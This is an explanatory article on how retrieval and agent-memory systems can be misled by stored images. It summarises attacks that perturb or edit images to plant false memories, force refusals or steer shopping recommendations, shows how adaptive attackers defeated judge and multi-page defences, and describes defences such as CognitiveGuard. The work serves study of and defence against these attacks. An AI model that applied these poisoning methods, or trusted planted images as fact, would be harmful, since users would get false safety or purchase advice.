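# Trust in retrieved images: how retrieval and memory systems are misled by stored pictures, and what verifying them would take

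## How systems store, retrieve and trust images

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches stored items relevant to a question from a collection called the knowledge base, then gives them to a language model as evidence for its answer. Early RAG systems fetched only text, but multimodal RAG also fetches images, such as photographs, charts, slides and scanned pages. AI assistants that work with someone over many sessions (agents) use the same method to recall earlier conversations. They keep these conversations, including the pictures the user sent, in a long-term memory and search it when a new question arrives.

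Systems retrieve outside evidence because models hallucinate and their training data goes out of date, according to *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 papers. The answer then depends on the stored item being right, and most systems that store images have no step that checks this.

### One photo, from upload to answer

Suppose a user sends her assistant a photo of her lunch, a bowl of noodles with crushed peanuts, and writes only "Lunch at the new place near the office." Three weeks later she asks, "My nephew has a peanut allergy. Can he eat the noodles I had near the office?" Her caption didn't mention any ingredients, so the assistant has to get the answer from the photo. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, uses a similar case, in which an assistant wrongly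 remembers a meal as free of an allergen. The paper also expresses the pipeline as three formulas.

The first covers storage. An encoder is a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that similar content gets nearby embeddings. Write $u_i$ for the user's message in turn $i$ of the conversation, $a_i$ for the assistant's reply and $x_i$ for the image. Then

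$$e_i = \mathrm{Encoder}(u_i, a_i, x_i) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. GME, the encoder that serves four of the five memory systems in the study, produces 1,536 numbers. In the simplest design the system files $e_i$ together with the message, the reply and the photo.

When a question $q$ arrives, an encoder embeds it as well, and the system fetches the $k$ entries of the memory $\mathcal{M}$ whose embeddings are most similar to it. This is top-k retrieval:

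$$\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{M}, k) = \text{top-}k \;\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathrm{Encoder}_q(q),\, e_i\big)$$

The usual choice for $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Finally the generator, a multimodal large language model (MLLM) that reads images as well as text, receives the question and the fetched entries and writes the answer $r$:

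$$r = \mathrm{MLLM}\big(q, \{(u_i, a_i, x_i)\}_{i \in \mathcal{R}(q,\mathcal{M},k)}\big)$$

The embedding $e_i$ does not appear in this last formula because it is used only to select which photo to retrieve; the generator processes the photo itself. At least two models therefore process the same picture, at different times and for different purposes, and nothing guarantees that they extract the same information from it.

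Three-number embeddings are enough to show the ranking. Let the question about the noodles have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), and let the memory hold four photos:

| Stored photo | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles near the office | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Pizza, another day | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.81 | 2 |
| Office lobby | (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.72 | 3 |
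| The user's dog | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 4 |

For the noodles, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.96. The two embeddings have lengths 1.00 and 0.99, and 0.96 divided by their product gives 0.97. With $k = 2$, the generator receives the noodles and the pizza.

Real systems vary this recipe. Some retrieve everything above a threshold instead of the best $k$ entries. Abootorabi and colleagues write the general case this way, with separate thresholds for text, images and other media. Large collections use approximate search because comparing the question with every entry takes too long. One system, from *M$^3$-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures, embeds each encyclopedia article's image and summary with CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders. It adds the two embeddings together and fetches the ten articles closest to the image in the question. The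 value of $k$ matters for trust because a false picture is the only evidence retrieved when $k = 1$, but one of ten results when $k = 10$.

### Captions, shared embeddings and screenshots

A typed question and a photograph are different kinds of thing, and a system needs some way to compare them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, a study of false images in knowledge bases, set out the two common ways. In caption-based retrieval a model first writes a caption $c_i$ for each image $I_i$, and the search then compares text with text:

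$$S_{\text{caption}}(q, I_i) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal{E}_t(q), \mathcal{E}_t(c_i)\big)$$

In shared-embedding retrieval an image encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ and a text encoder $\mathcal{E}_t$, trained together, place pictures and sentences in one space, and no caption is necessary:

$$S_{\text{shared}}(q, I_i) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal{E}_t(q), \mathcal{E}_v(I_i)\big)$$

Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe captioning images and searching the captions as typical practice, and compared it with embedding the images directly. They wrote 40 questions about one large company's earnings calls, each of which needed both a passage of the transcript and a slide. In one arm, GPT-5 described every slide in words and the system searched the descriptions. In the other, the system embedded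 the slides directly. Mean average precision over the top five results, a score that rewards placing relevant items high, was 13 points higher with direct embedding, a relative gain of 32%. The question set is small, and the two arms used different embedding models, so captioning may not account for the whole difference. *mRAG* (2025), which compared retrieval set-ups for questions that contain an image, also found that captions can hurt retrieval. Adding machine captions to both the question's image and the stored images made retrieval drastically worse, while adding them only to the question's image improved it by about one point.

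Caption systems also differ in what they pass to the generator, and this difference matters more for trust than retrieval accuracy does. In Lumer and colleagues' caption arm, the generator receives the description but not the slide. In the version that Liang and colleagues study, the caption serves only as an index, and the generator receives the picture.

A caption also leaves out details. For the noodle photo, a captioning model might well write "a bowl of noodles with vegetables on a café table", which is enough to find the photo but omits the peanuts. Liang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of a rooster. When they prompted a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for a caption, its attention spread over the whole picture. When they asked how many toes a rooster has, its attention moved to the foot. A detail missing from the text that someone might inspect can therefore still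 determine the answer.

Shared embeddings can miss small details. In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the GME encoder received every image scaled down to at most 224 pixels on its longer side. At that size, crushed peanuts may occupy only a few pixels. The embedding represents the general scene well, such as a bowl of noodles in a café, but it wasn't designed to identify what is on top of the noodles.

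A third design treats whole pages as pictures. ColPali, which Abootorabi and colleagues credit with starting this line, embeds patches of a page image without the usual text extraction. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, PixelRAG, which renders web pages as screenshot tiles, indexes them by visual embedding, and passes the best-ranked tiles to the generator as pixels. This keeps layout, typography and colour that extraction would lose. It also means that a page's words reach the generator as part of an image, so any doubt about images extends to the text. If the restaurant's menu is stored as a screenshot, for example, that doubt applies to its allergen column.

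### What an agent's memory keeps

An agent's memory fills up with whatever the user sends, while a company's knowledge base usually has someone who decides what goes into it. Guo and colleagues surveyed 297 memory architectures for multimodal agents and found that image memories mostly keep the original picture, or a pointer to it, and use embeddings only to find it again. They explain that a single image takes little storage, and that nobody writing a caption can foresee which detail a later question will be about. For long video, systems tend to rely more on text.

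Bouzidi and colleagues tested four systems that keep the raw image but differ in how they retrieve it. MuRAG keeps a flat list and ranks it by cosine similarity. NGMemory builds a graph by linking each new entry to earlier ones with similar embeddings, and at question time it follows links outward from the best matches. A photo can therefore reach the generator because it resembles another photo, even if it doesn't rank near the top itself. AUGUSTUS gives half the weight to embedding similarity and half to keywords that a model extracts from the turn's text. UniversalRAG first has a model sort the question into one of three bins (no retrieval, documents or images). If the model picks the wrong bin, the system never retrieves the noodle photo.

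The fifth system, Mem0, is a memory layer that developers add to their own assistants. Unlike the other four, it turns each picture into text before storing anything. In the set-up that Bouzidi and colleagues describe, a vision model writes a dense description of the image, a second pass breaks the turn into short self-contained facts, and only the facts go into the searchable store. Mem0's own store does not hold the original picture, but their test harness has an option to re-attach it at recall. For the noodles, the store might contain "The user ate noodles with vegetables at a restaurant near her office."

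The product's documentation is consistent with this. According to Mem0's *Multimodal Support* page, a vision model extracts text and key details from each image, and the system stores the result as standard memories, alongside those from text. Developers must switch vision on; otherwise the system silently drops turns that contain images. In one worked example, similar to the noodle case, a user sends a photo of a restaurant menu with a note about an allergy, and the stored memories should capture both so that later searches can combine them. To verify that the feature works, the page advises developers to confirm that the memories contain text derived from the image, search for a detail from it, and watch the upload time. It also recommends checking file format and size, and logging the address an image came from to help troubleshoot failed uploads. These steps test whether extraction took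 place, but not whether the menu is genuine or current. A second vendor's page, memU's *Multimodal Memory*, likewise describes retrieval over text-based memory items, whatever the original data type.

Converting pictures to text has some practical advantages. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, reports that storing raw multimodal data often wastes memory and lowers performance. People can also read and correct text, and any later language model can use it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, reports that storing only text makes retrieval efficient but grounding fragile, while storing raw media preserves the evidence but requires more storage and indexing and raises privacy concerns.

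Text stores and raw image stores both carry risks for trust. In a text store, a vision model reads each image once, at upload. If it misses the peanuts or repeats something false in the image, the error is permanent, because the system keeps only a fluent sentence and has no picture to check it against. A raw store lets the system examine the picture again at every retrieval, but it also passes anything wrong with the picture to the generator each time.

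Hybrid designs combine searchable text with stored images. *MemVerse* (2025) describes a memory that searches text but keeps the original images, which a model can reach through pointers attached to the text. MementoGUI, a memory for agents that operate software, stores a written summary of each selected step with a crop of the relevant screen region. Guo and colleagues expect such source-linked memory to become prominent. Linking to a source image still leaves open what the system should do with the image after retrieving it.

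### Where trust enters

Every comparison in the standard pipeline measures relevance, and neither formula has a term for whether the photo is trustworthy. Suppose someone removed the peanuts from the noodle photo, and the altered version had the embedding (0.88, 0.42, 0.12). Its similarity to the question would be 0.973, against 0.970 for the true photo. The altered photo still shows noodles near the office, so it ranks just as high. These numbers are invented, but Liang and colleagues found similar closeness in 180 pairs of original and edited images. In a shared embedding space, 98.9% of the pairs lay within a cosine distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.2.

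The problem can also occur without an attacker. *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026) notes that similarity search over stored images can return pictures that are related to the question but are outdated or conflict with one another. If the restaurant changed its recipe last week, the search still returns the old photo first.

The prompt also pushes the model to rely on whatever was retrieved. Lumer and colleagues use what they describe as a standard template, which contains the question and the retrieved material and instructs the model to ground its answer in that material. This is sensible when the evidence is good, since RAG is meant to stop the model from answering from its training alone. But it also removes one of the few remaining points where a doubtful picture could be questioned.

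Whatever resistance a generator has to misleading images comes from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone. A model that can already answer how many toes a rooster has, for example, has some basis for rejecting a picture that shows the wrong number. But no training data covers what a particular user ate three weeks ago, so for personal memory the stored record is often the only evidence the system has. Allergy advice relies on such records.

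Bouzidi and colleagues say that agents are built to assume a retrieved image is a "faithful record" of what they once observed, and that existing memory pipelines have no built-in way to verify it. They have an interest in saying so because their attack depends on it, but the other evidence is consistent with their claim. Mem0's documentation describes no verification step, and Guo and colleagues list "provenance-aware memory" among directions for future work. The closest feature in current designs is what Guo and colleagues call memory revision, where a model compares incoming evidence with existing records and keeps, changes or deletes them. This can catch a contradiction between two entries, but if the only record of a lunch is one photo, there is no other entry to compare it with.

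### Four questions in the phrase "faithful record"

"Faithful record" sounds like a single property. It bundles at least four questions:

1. Are the bytes of the file unchanged since the system stored it?
2. Did the image come from the source it claims to come from?
3. Do the models read in it what a person sees?
4. Is what it shows true?

People slide between these easily, and a product that answers one may look as if it had answered all of them. The noodle photo can fail each one separately:

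| What happened to the photo | Unchanged since storage? | From the claimed source? | Models read what a person sees? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storage service later shrank the file to save space | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague photographed the bowl, and the user sent the picture as her own | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software on the phone added faint noise before upload, and models now read plain rice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
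| The phone's clean-up tool erased the peanuts as clutter before upload | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row has exactly one "no", so three yeses don't guarantee a fourth. A "no" can also be harmless. In the first two rows, the shrunken file and the colleague's photo both still show the peanuts, so a system that rejected them would lose good evidence.

The first question is the easiest to answer but probably the least informative here, because the entry points that Bouzidi and colleagues consider realistic all come before storage: a compromised image host, a malicious software component between the camera and the agent, or a web page with an already altered picture. In each case, the system receives an altered file and stores it intact.

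The second question is about people and devices. An honest user can send a misleading picture from her own phone, and a restaurant can publish a photo of a dish it now makes differently.

The third question covers several models. The encoder, the captioning model and the generator may each interpret the picture differently, and the rooster example shows that one model may attend to different parts of it depending on the prompt. A yes to this question for the caption therefore doesn't establish a yes for the generated answer.

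The fourth is the one the user cares about, and it depends on facts outside the file. Pixels alone cannot establish whether the bowl on the table had peanuts on it that day. Even an accurate photo may not be enough. If the kitchen fries in peanut oil, a photo of noodles with nothing on top is accurate but still doesn't justify telling the nephew he can eat them.

### How studies describe and count attacks

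Poisoning means placing false or manipulated items in a knowledge base or memory so that later answers go wrong. Studies of poisoning mostly use two kinds of image. A perturbed image has small pixel changes that are hard for a person to see but change what a model reads in it, which is a failure on the third question. An edited image has had its visible content changed so that it plausibly shows something false, which is a failure on the fourth.

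Studies also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's internal models and can compute how changing the image will affect their output, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no such access. Bouzidi and colleagues work in the black-box setting, preparing their images using publicly available encoders and relying on the effect carrying over to the target. Liang and colleagues also work in the black-box setting, but they change what the picture visibly shows, so their method does not depend on any particular encoder.

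The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the attacker gets the intended effect, but each study defines that effect for itself. Liang and colleagues report three rates: how often the system retrieves the false image, how often the generator gives the attacker's answer when it receives that image, and how often both happen in the full pipeline. The full-pipeline rate cannot exceed either of the other two, so a generation rate quoted alone overstates how exposed a system is. They count only the 4,416 false images, out of 6,046 attempts, that passed their own verification step.

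Bouzidi and colleagues define a successful attack in two ways. When the attacker replaces the picture in a conversation that already discusses it, the attack succeeds if the answer resembles the attacker's target picture closely enough. When the picture arrives on a fresh topic, the answer must contain the specific false claim. They also give a conditional rate that excludes every question for which retrieval missed the false entry. Two studies can thus both report "60%" when, for example, the assistant described the wrong bowl in one and told the user the noodles were safe in the other.

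## Images altered so that models see something else

The user in the noodle example still sees peanuts when she opens her stored photo, but the models that process it interpret it as a bowl of fruit. An attacker causes this by slightly changing colour values across the whole picture, in a pattern computed to mislead the models. Such a photo fails only the test of whether models interpret it as a person would.

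### How a small change moves an embedding

A digital photo stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one per colour. Studies limit the attacker with a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change to any one of these numbers, written as a fraction of the full range. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With 16/255, it can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. If $\delta$ is the change to the picture, the bound is

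$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest single entry of $\delta$. Nothing limits how many values change, and the attacker can change all of them.

Faint noise can greatly change what an encoder sees in a picture if an attacker chooses the pattern, because many tiny changes add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Suppose that moving any one of them across its full range would change the picture's similarity to some target by 0.00005. If each value can move by at most 16/255 of its range, it contributes only about 0.000003. But an attacker who has the encoder can compute which direction raises the similarity for every value and push them all that way, for a total gain of 0.47. In the earlier ranking example, that would raise the photo of the user's dog from 0.22 to 0.69. Random noise of the same strength typically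 shifts the similarity by only about 0.001, because most of the contributions cancel out. The sensitivity used here is invented, and real encoders don't respond linearly, so attackers recompute the directions as they go.

In LUCID, the attack that Bouzidi and colleagues designed, the attacker starts from a source photo $x_s$ and picks a target picture $x^*$ that shows the false content, along with its caption $c^*$. The attacker then solves

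$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(x_s + \delta,\; x^*,\; c^*)$$

The score $\mathcal{L}$ increases as the embedding of the altered photo gets closer to that of either the target picture or the caption. The caption is included because some systems store a written description of each image, and the attacker wants the model that generates it to give a false description. For the noodle photo, the target picture $x^*$ might be a fruit bowl and the caption $c^*$ might be "a bowl of sliced fresh fruit".

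In the black-box setting, the attacker computes the directions with a public stand-in for the target encoder. This often works because encoders trained to match pictures with captions on similar web data rely on many of the same features, so a change that pushes one encoder toward "fruit" acts on features that another also uses. Bouzidi and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest between models that share a design or a training objective. They compute their changes on three CLIP-type encoders at once so that the pattern doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. Transfer between encoders is an observed tendency, and the studies below show that it doesn't always hold.

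### LUCID's two modes

LUCID has two modes. In-context poisoning replaces a picture that earlier text already describes. Out-of-context injection adds a picture on a new topic with a neutral message, so no earlier text contradicts it. Bouzidi and colleagues used injection to plant false beliefs about the name of a place, the author of a document, whether a dish is safe for someone with an allergy, and whether an exercise is safe after surgery.

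They ran both modes on Mem-Gallery, a set of long conversations between five fictional users and an assistant. It has 1,071 turns, about a third of them with images, and 346 questions about what the users said or showed. As a benchmark for the perturbed pictures, they also tested an "oracle" condition, in which the real target picture sits in memory. With GPT-4o writing the answers, the results by memory system were:

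| Memory system | Poisoning: answer resembles the target | Poisoning: judged answer quality, before and after | Injection: answer contains the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | 81.5% | 0.726 → 0.530 | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 79.3% | 0.752 → 0.596 | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | 61.8% | 0.621 → 0.500 | 37.5% |
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3% | 0.656 → 0.530 | 43.8% |
| NGMemory | 37.2% | 0.778 → 0.571 | 81.3% |

Bouzidi and colleagues report average attack success rates of 61.6% for poisoning and 58.4% for injection. NGMemory has the lowest rate in one mode and the highest in the other, so no system is the safest in both. Turning pictures into text, as Mem0 does, doesn't remove the problem. The altered picture then has to mislead the model that describes it, which is harder than misleading an encoder, but the attack still succeeded in many cases.

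The choice of answering model matters too. All of these results use UniversalRAG:

| Answering model | Poisoning | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.0% | 56.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the outlier. The system retrieved the poisoned entry for 80.8% of the questions, but the answers resembled the attacker's target in only 6.0%. The picture still lowered the judged quality of the answers from 0.552 to 0.475. The model isn't resistant in general, since it repeated the planted claim in more than half of the injection questions.

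### What the two averages measure

The 61.6% for poisoning measures resemblance to the attacker's target, not the share of answers that went wrong. In the oracle condition, resemblance equals the retrieval rate by construction, as Bouzidi and colleagues note. With perturbed pictures, the resemblance rate in the comparison of memory systems is 0.89 times the retrieval rate in all five cases (37.2% against 41.9% for NGMemory, 81.5% against 91.7% for MuRAG), so it adds almost no information about the answers. Retrieval is also a weak sign of success here, because the poisoned turn keeps its original text and a question about that lunch should retrieve it anyway. For UniversalRAG with GPT-4o, the resemblance rate is 79.3% in one of the paper's tables and 89.2%, exactly the retrieval rate, in another.

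The judged quality of the answers is the better measure of harm. A model scored each answer against the correct one, and the scores fell by 0.12 to 0.21, a real loss but much smaller than the headline suggests. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that many Mem-Gallery questions can be answered from the text alone, and they expect larger losses where the picture is the deciding evidence. The noodle photo is such a case. Their expectation is reasonable, but these results don't test it.

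The injection figure is closer to what a user would care about, but the sample is small. Every GPT-4o percentage in that column is a multiple of one sixteenth, which is consistent with 16 test questions per system. The five systems together had 47 successes in 80 trials, or 58.8% (the paper's 58.4% seems to be an error). For nine successes in 16, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 77%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is four questions. Only GPT-4o-mini's figure is consistent with a larger sample, at 39 successes in 80.

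For two of the four planted beliefs, the false answer is "yes, it is safe". Some models would give that answer without any attack if, for instance, they missed the cheese in a pasta dish. Measuring how often this happens requires running the same turn with an unaltered photo, and the results tables contain no success rate for that case.

It is also unclear whether the altered pixels alone caused the effect. Bouzidi and colleagues present LUCID as an attack on images only, in which the stored caption comes from whatever model reads the altered picture. But their appendix says the poisoning procedure replaces both the image and the caption field, and that the new caption states the wrong answer at the start and again at the end. The planted injection turns also start out with the target's caption. If such captions reached the stores, part of the effect came from text that the attacker supposedly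 cannot change. Under injection, perturbed pictures and real target pictures each succeeded 47 times in 80. Either near-perfect perturbations or captions that carried the claim in both conditions could produce that tie. Success fell by about half when the researchers blurred or compressed the images and captioned them afresh, which fits either explanation.

LUCID's budget is 16/255, about 6% of the full range, while the other three studies covered here use 8/255 as their standard budget. Bouzidi and colleagues call LUCID's changes imperceptible but report no test with viewers. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026), a study of attacks on a shopping assistant's memory, collected human ratings of how well altered images escape notice. On a scale of 1 to 5, images at 8/255 scored 4.2 and images at 16/255 scored 3.4. Different attacks leave different patterns, so these ratings don't transfer exactly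 to LUCID, but "hard to notice at a glance" is a safer description of its images than "imperceptible".

### One altered page in a document collection

A company that stores scanned pages faces a different version of the problem, because the attacker may need to add only one page. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested this on systems that retrieve pages as pictures. The attacker starts from an arbitrary page and alters it to meet two conditions at once: the system has to retrieve the page, and the generator has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

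$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is small when the page's embedding lies close to the chosen questions, and $\mathcal{L}_G$ is small when the generator is likely to produce the chosen answer. In the main tests the attacker knows both models, and also holds sample questions and a tenth of the pages.

The universal attack is meant to get one altered page retrieved for every possible question and make the generator refuse to answer, which would disable the whole system. With an older encoder, CLIP-ViT-Large, the page ranked first for every test question on a collection of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence, and for 64% to 73% of questions on a collection of restaurant sustainability reports. Two newer encoders, ColPali and GME, never ranked it first in either collection, though it reached the top five for up to 10% of questions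 with ColPali and up to 35% with GME. The generators, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had almost no resistance of their own. When Shereen and colleagues gave them the page directly, they produced the refusal word for word in nearly every pairing.

Shereen and colleagues offer an explanation based on maps of the embedding space. CLIP-ViT-Large places questions in one region and pages in another, so altering a single page can move it close to all the questions. ColPali and GME mix questions and pages, and no single spot is close to every question. ColPali's method of comparing a question with a page piece by piece also seems to make it more robust, since it was less robust with other scoring methods.

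This protection disappears when the attacker targets only one question. In the targeted attack, all three encoders ranked the altered page top for the chosen question and never for the others, and the generators' answers almost matched the false answer. A page that GPT-4o generated on request, with no hidden pattern, also ranked top and led to answers with a similarity of 0.79 to 1.00 to the intended one, so an ordinary false page may be enough for a single question. The pixel attack has a clearer advantage when the attacker targets several related questions. When Shereen and colleagues aimed one altered page at five questions, it ranked top for all five with CLIP and ColPali and for three with GME, while the generated page ranked top for only one or two. Retrieving the page still didn't guarantee the false answer, since the responses with ColPali and SmolVLM bore little relation to the attacker's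 text.

They also tried three defences that people already use for text:

- Retrieving five pages instead of one cut the universal attack from 95% to zero. An adaptive attacker, one who knows which check is in use and designs the image to pass it, brought it back to 100% by preparing the page for five.
- Asking a model to judge whether the page and the answer were relevant and consistent worked well with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which rejected every attacked case. SmolVLM accepted 75% of the targeted answers as faithful to the page. An attacker who included the judge in the computation could pass it completely, but an image prepared for one judge mostly failed with the other.
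- Rephrasing the question made almost no difference. The universal attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

The published scores for the judges cover only attacked cases, so they don't show how many legitimate answers Qwen2.5-VL-3B would also have rejected. Shereen and colleagues point out that a majority vote among retrieved pages should easily catch a single planted page, though it would add delay and might reduce accuracy.

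### Why a stored image keeps doing harm

A misleading photo in a single prompt can spoil one answer, and the user may notice and try again. A stored photo is retrieved whenever a question resembles it. The upload may be weeks old by then, so the user has little reason to connect a bad answer with it. In a shared knowledge base, the same image is retrieved for everyone who asks about the topic. The error can also spread into stored text. For example, if the assistant has said that a noodle dish contained no peanuts, that reply may remain in storage after someone deletes the picture.

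None of the memory systems that Bouzidi and colleagues examined at the storage stage rejected or merged a planted entry. To see whether later conversation displaces the false memory, they asked the test questions immediately, after three more turns, and after six. The attack succeeded 45%, 55% and 50% of the time against NGMemory, and 65%, 45% and 75% of the time against UniversalRAG. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that UniversalRAG grows more vulnerable with time, but its rate falls before it rises, and all the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with only about 20 questions. The results do suggest that six more turns gave no protection, though six turns is a short span for a memory meant to last months.

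Planting more images didn't reliably help the attacker. One image per category was enough for a workable attack, with success rates of 39% on UniversalRAG and 36% on AUGUSTUS. Planting five per category raised success to 59% on UniversalRAG but lowered it to 31% on AUGUSTUS, apparently because the planted entries competed for the same places in the results.

An image can also persist within a single long conversation. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied chats in which the user shares a picture once and the model keeps processing it at every later turn. No database is involved. The attacker posts an appealing picture online, say of a little-known landmark, and a user downloads it and asks a chatbot where it is. The altered picture has to satisfy two aims together:

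$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \log p(\text{normal reply} \mid \text{first question}) + \log p(\text{planted reply} \mid \text{chat so far, trigger question})$$

The first term keeps the model helpful when the user asks about the landmark. The second makes it give the planted reply when she asks something like which stock to buy. Schlarmann and Hein also varied the length of the chat while computing the change, so that the picture would work early or late in a conversation.

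The experiments covered four planted replies (a stock, a political party, a phone and a car that doesn't exist) and three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. An attack counted as successful only if the planted reply appeared at the trigger question and no trace of it appeared before. The attack succeeded on some pictures for every model and every reply, in chats of up to 27 turns, although the attacker had prepared for no more than eight. Rewording the questions reduced its success only slightly. A simpler attack that aimed only at the planted reply failed almost entirely after the first turn, so an attacker has to design for persistence. Attackers can also test their pictures in advance and post only the ones that work, so an average success rate understates the danger to people who see the posted pictures.

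A memory system that stores raw images and later passes an altered one to the generator recreates the situation Schlarmann and Hein studied, though they didn't test their attack on such a system.

Qian's setting combines the two kinds of persistence. A shopping assistant remembers pictures that users upload, such as a photo of their living room, and consults them weeks later when planning purchases. An altered photo has no effect until the user makes a related request, such as one for office furniture, and then it steers the recommendation toward a product the attacker wants to sell. Qian built a simulated shop with 1,000 sessions covering general shopping, interior design and travel. Without a defence, 85.1% of final recommendations matched the attacker's goal.

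Some of those matches would have happened anyway, because the promoted product may suit the request. Qian therefore also used control runs to count only the cases attributable to the poisoned memory, which gave 82.3%. Human annotators put the figure at 78.1%. In about 78% of the attributed cases, the assistant's written reasoning mentioned hidden content from the altered picture that the user had never asked about. This is better evidence of cause than the resemblance score in LUCID, although it comes from scripted users in an artificial shop.

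### How far the changes carry over

The four studies disagree about how well an image prepared on one model works on another. Bouzidi and colleagues are the most pessimistic, concluding that using a different encoder offers defenders little protection. They replaced the memory system's encoder and repeated the injection attack. With SigLIP, an encoder trained somewhat differently from CLIP, AUGUSTUS and NGMemory retrieved the planted entry for only 15% to 45% of questions. With GME, which differs more from CLIP, retrieval stayed at 80% or above and the attack succeeded in 45% to 60% of cases. But the planted turn also contains text, and a separate test of caption filters showed that the text alone was enough for some systems to retrieve it, so the high retrieval with GME doesn't prove that the altered pixels misled it.

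In Qian's results, the attack was moderately less successful on encoders the attacker hadn't used, averaging 68.8%, compared with 81.2% when the attacker prepared the image on the same encoder that the memory used. The lower figure is fairer for a black-box attack, because the memory in the main experiment runs on CLIP-ViT-L/14, which is also one of the attacker's public encoders. Success fell by about 30 points with DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Requiring CLIP and DINOv2 to agree lowered the attack's success further, but also made the recommendations worse.

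Shereen and colleagues saw no carry-over between models. Their universal page, prepared on CLIP, failed against ColPali and GME, but this is weak evidence because pages prepared specifically for those encoders had also failed. Their table for targeted pages shows zero retrieval even where the encoder stayed the same and only the generator changed, which conflicts with the 100% they report elsewhere. The evidence on generators is clearer. A page that made SmolVLM refuse word for word had no such effect on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the reverse was also true.

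The difference probably comes from what each attack has to achieve. Shereen and colleagues prepared a page using one encoder and one generator, and they wanted the generator to produce an exact sentence. LUCID uses several encoders and only has to make the picture seem to be about something else. Shifting the general meaning relies on features that many models share, while producing an exact sentence depends on the details of one model. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but it fits a result from Schlarmann and Hein, who tried to produce specific replies and found that their attacks transferred only between closely related models. Pictures prepared on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two specialised models built from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that adapts a public model may therefore get very little protection from keeping its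 version secret. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacks on models available only through a paid interface as an open challenge.

Newer models are not consistently safer. Schlarmann and Hein found Qwen3-VL generally more robust than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, but in LUCID's injection tests, which used few questions, GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Qian's attack reached 79.5% on GPT-4V, 76.8% on Qwen-VL-Max and 74.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for current systems. Encoders deserve separate attention because a company can upgrade its answering model but keep the old encoder and its index.

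### A check at upload and another at retrieval

Qian also built a defence called CognitiveGuard and measured the delay it adds. CognitiveGuard checks each image once when the system stores it (the write-time check) and again whenever the system retrieves it (the read-time check).

At upload, a generative model adds noise to the picture and then reconstructs a clean version. The aim is to wash out the attacker's pattern and keep the visible content. At retrieval, the defence asks how much each remembered image influences the outcome. The assistant makes its plan $P$ with all the retrieved memories, then makes a second plan $P_{-m}$ without memory $m$. A text encoder $E$ compares the two:

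$$D(m) = 1 - \cos\big(E(P),\, E(P_{-m})\big)$$

If $D(m)$ exceeds 0.7, the defence flags the memory as suspiciously decisive. A language model also rates each memory's relevance to the request, and the defence flags memories with low ratings.

| Defence in the simulated shop | Attacks that still succeeded through memory | Delay per upload | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | none | none |
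| Tracking where images came from | 79.8% | none | 0.08 s |
| Moderating the output | 78.9% | none | 0.2 s |
| Filtering the input | 71.5% | none | 0.1 s |
| Reconstructing the image only | 45.2% | 0.3 s | none |
| CognitiveGuard, one memory at a time | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s |
| CognitiveGuard, memories in parallel | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |
| CognitiveGuard, smaller model and fewer memories | 12.1% | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

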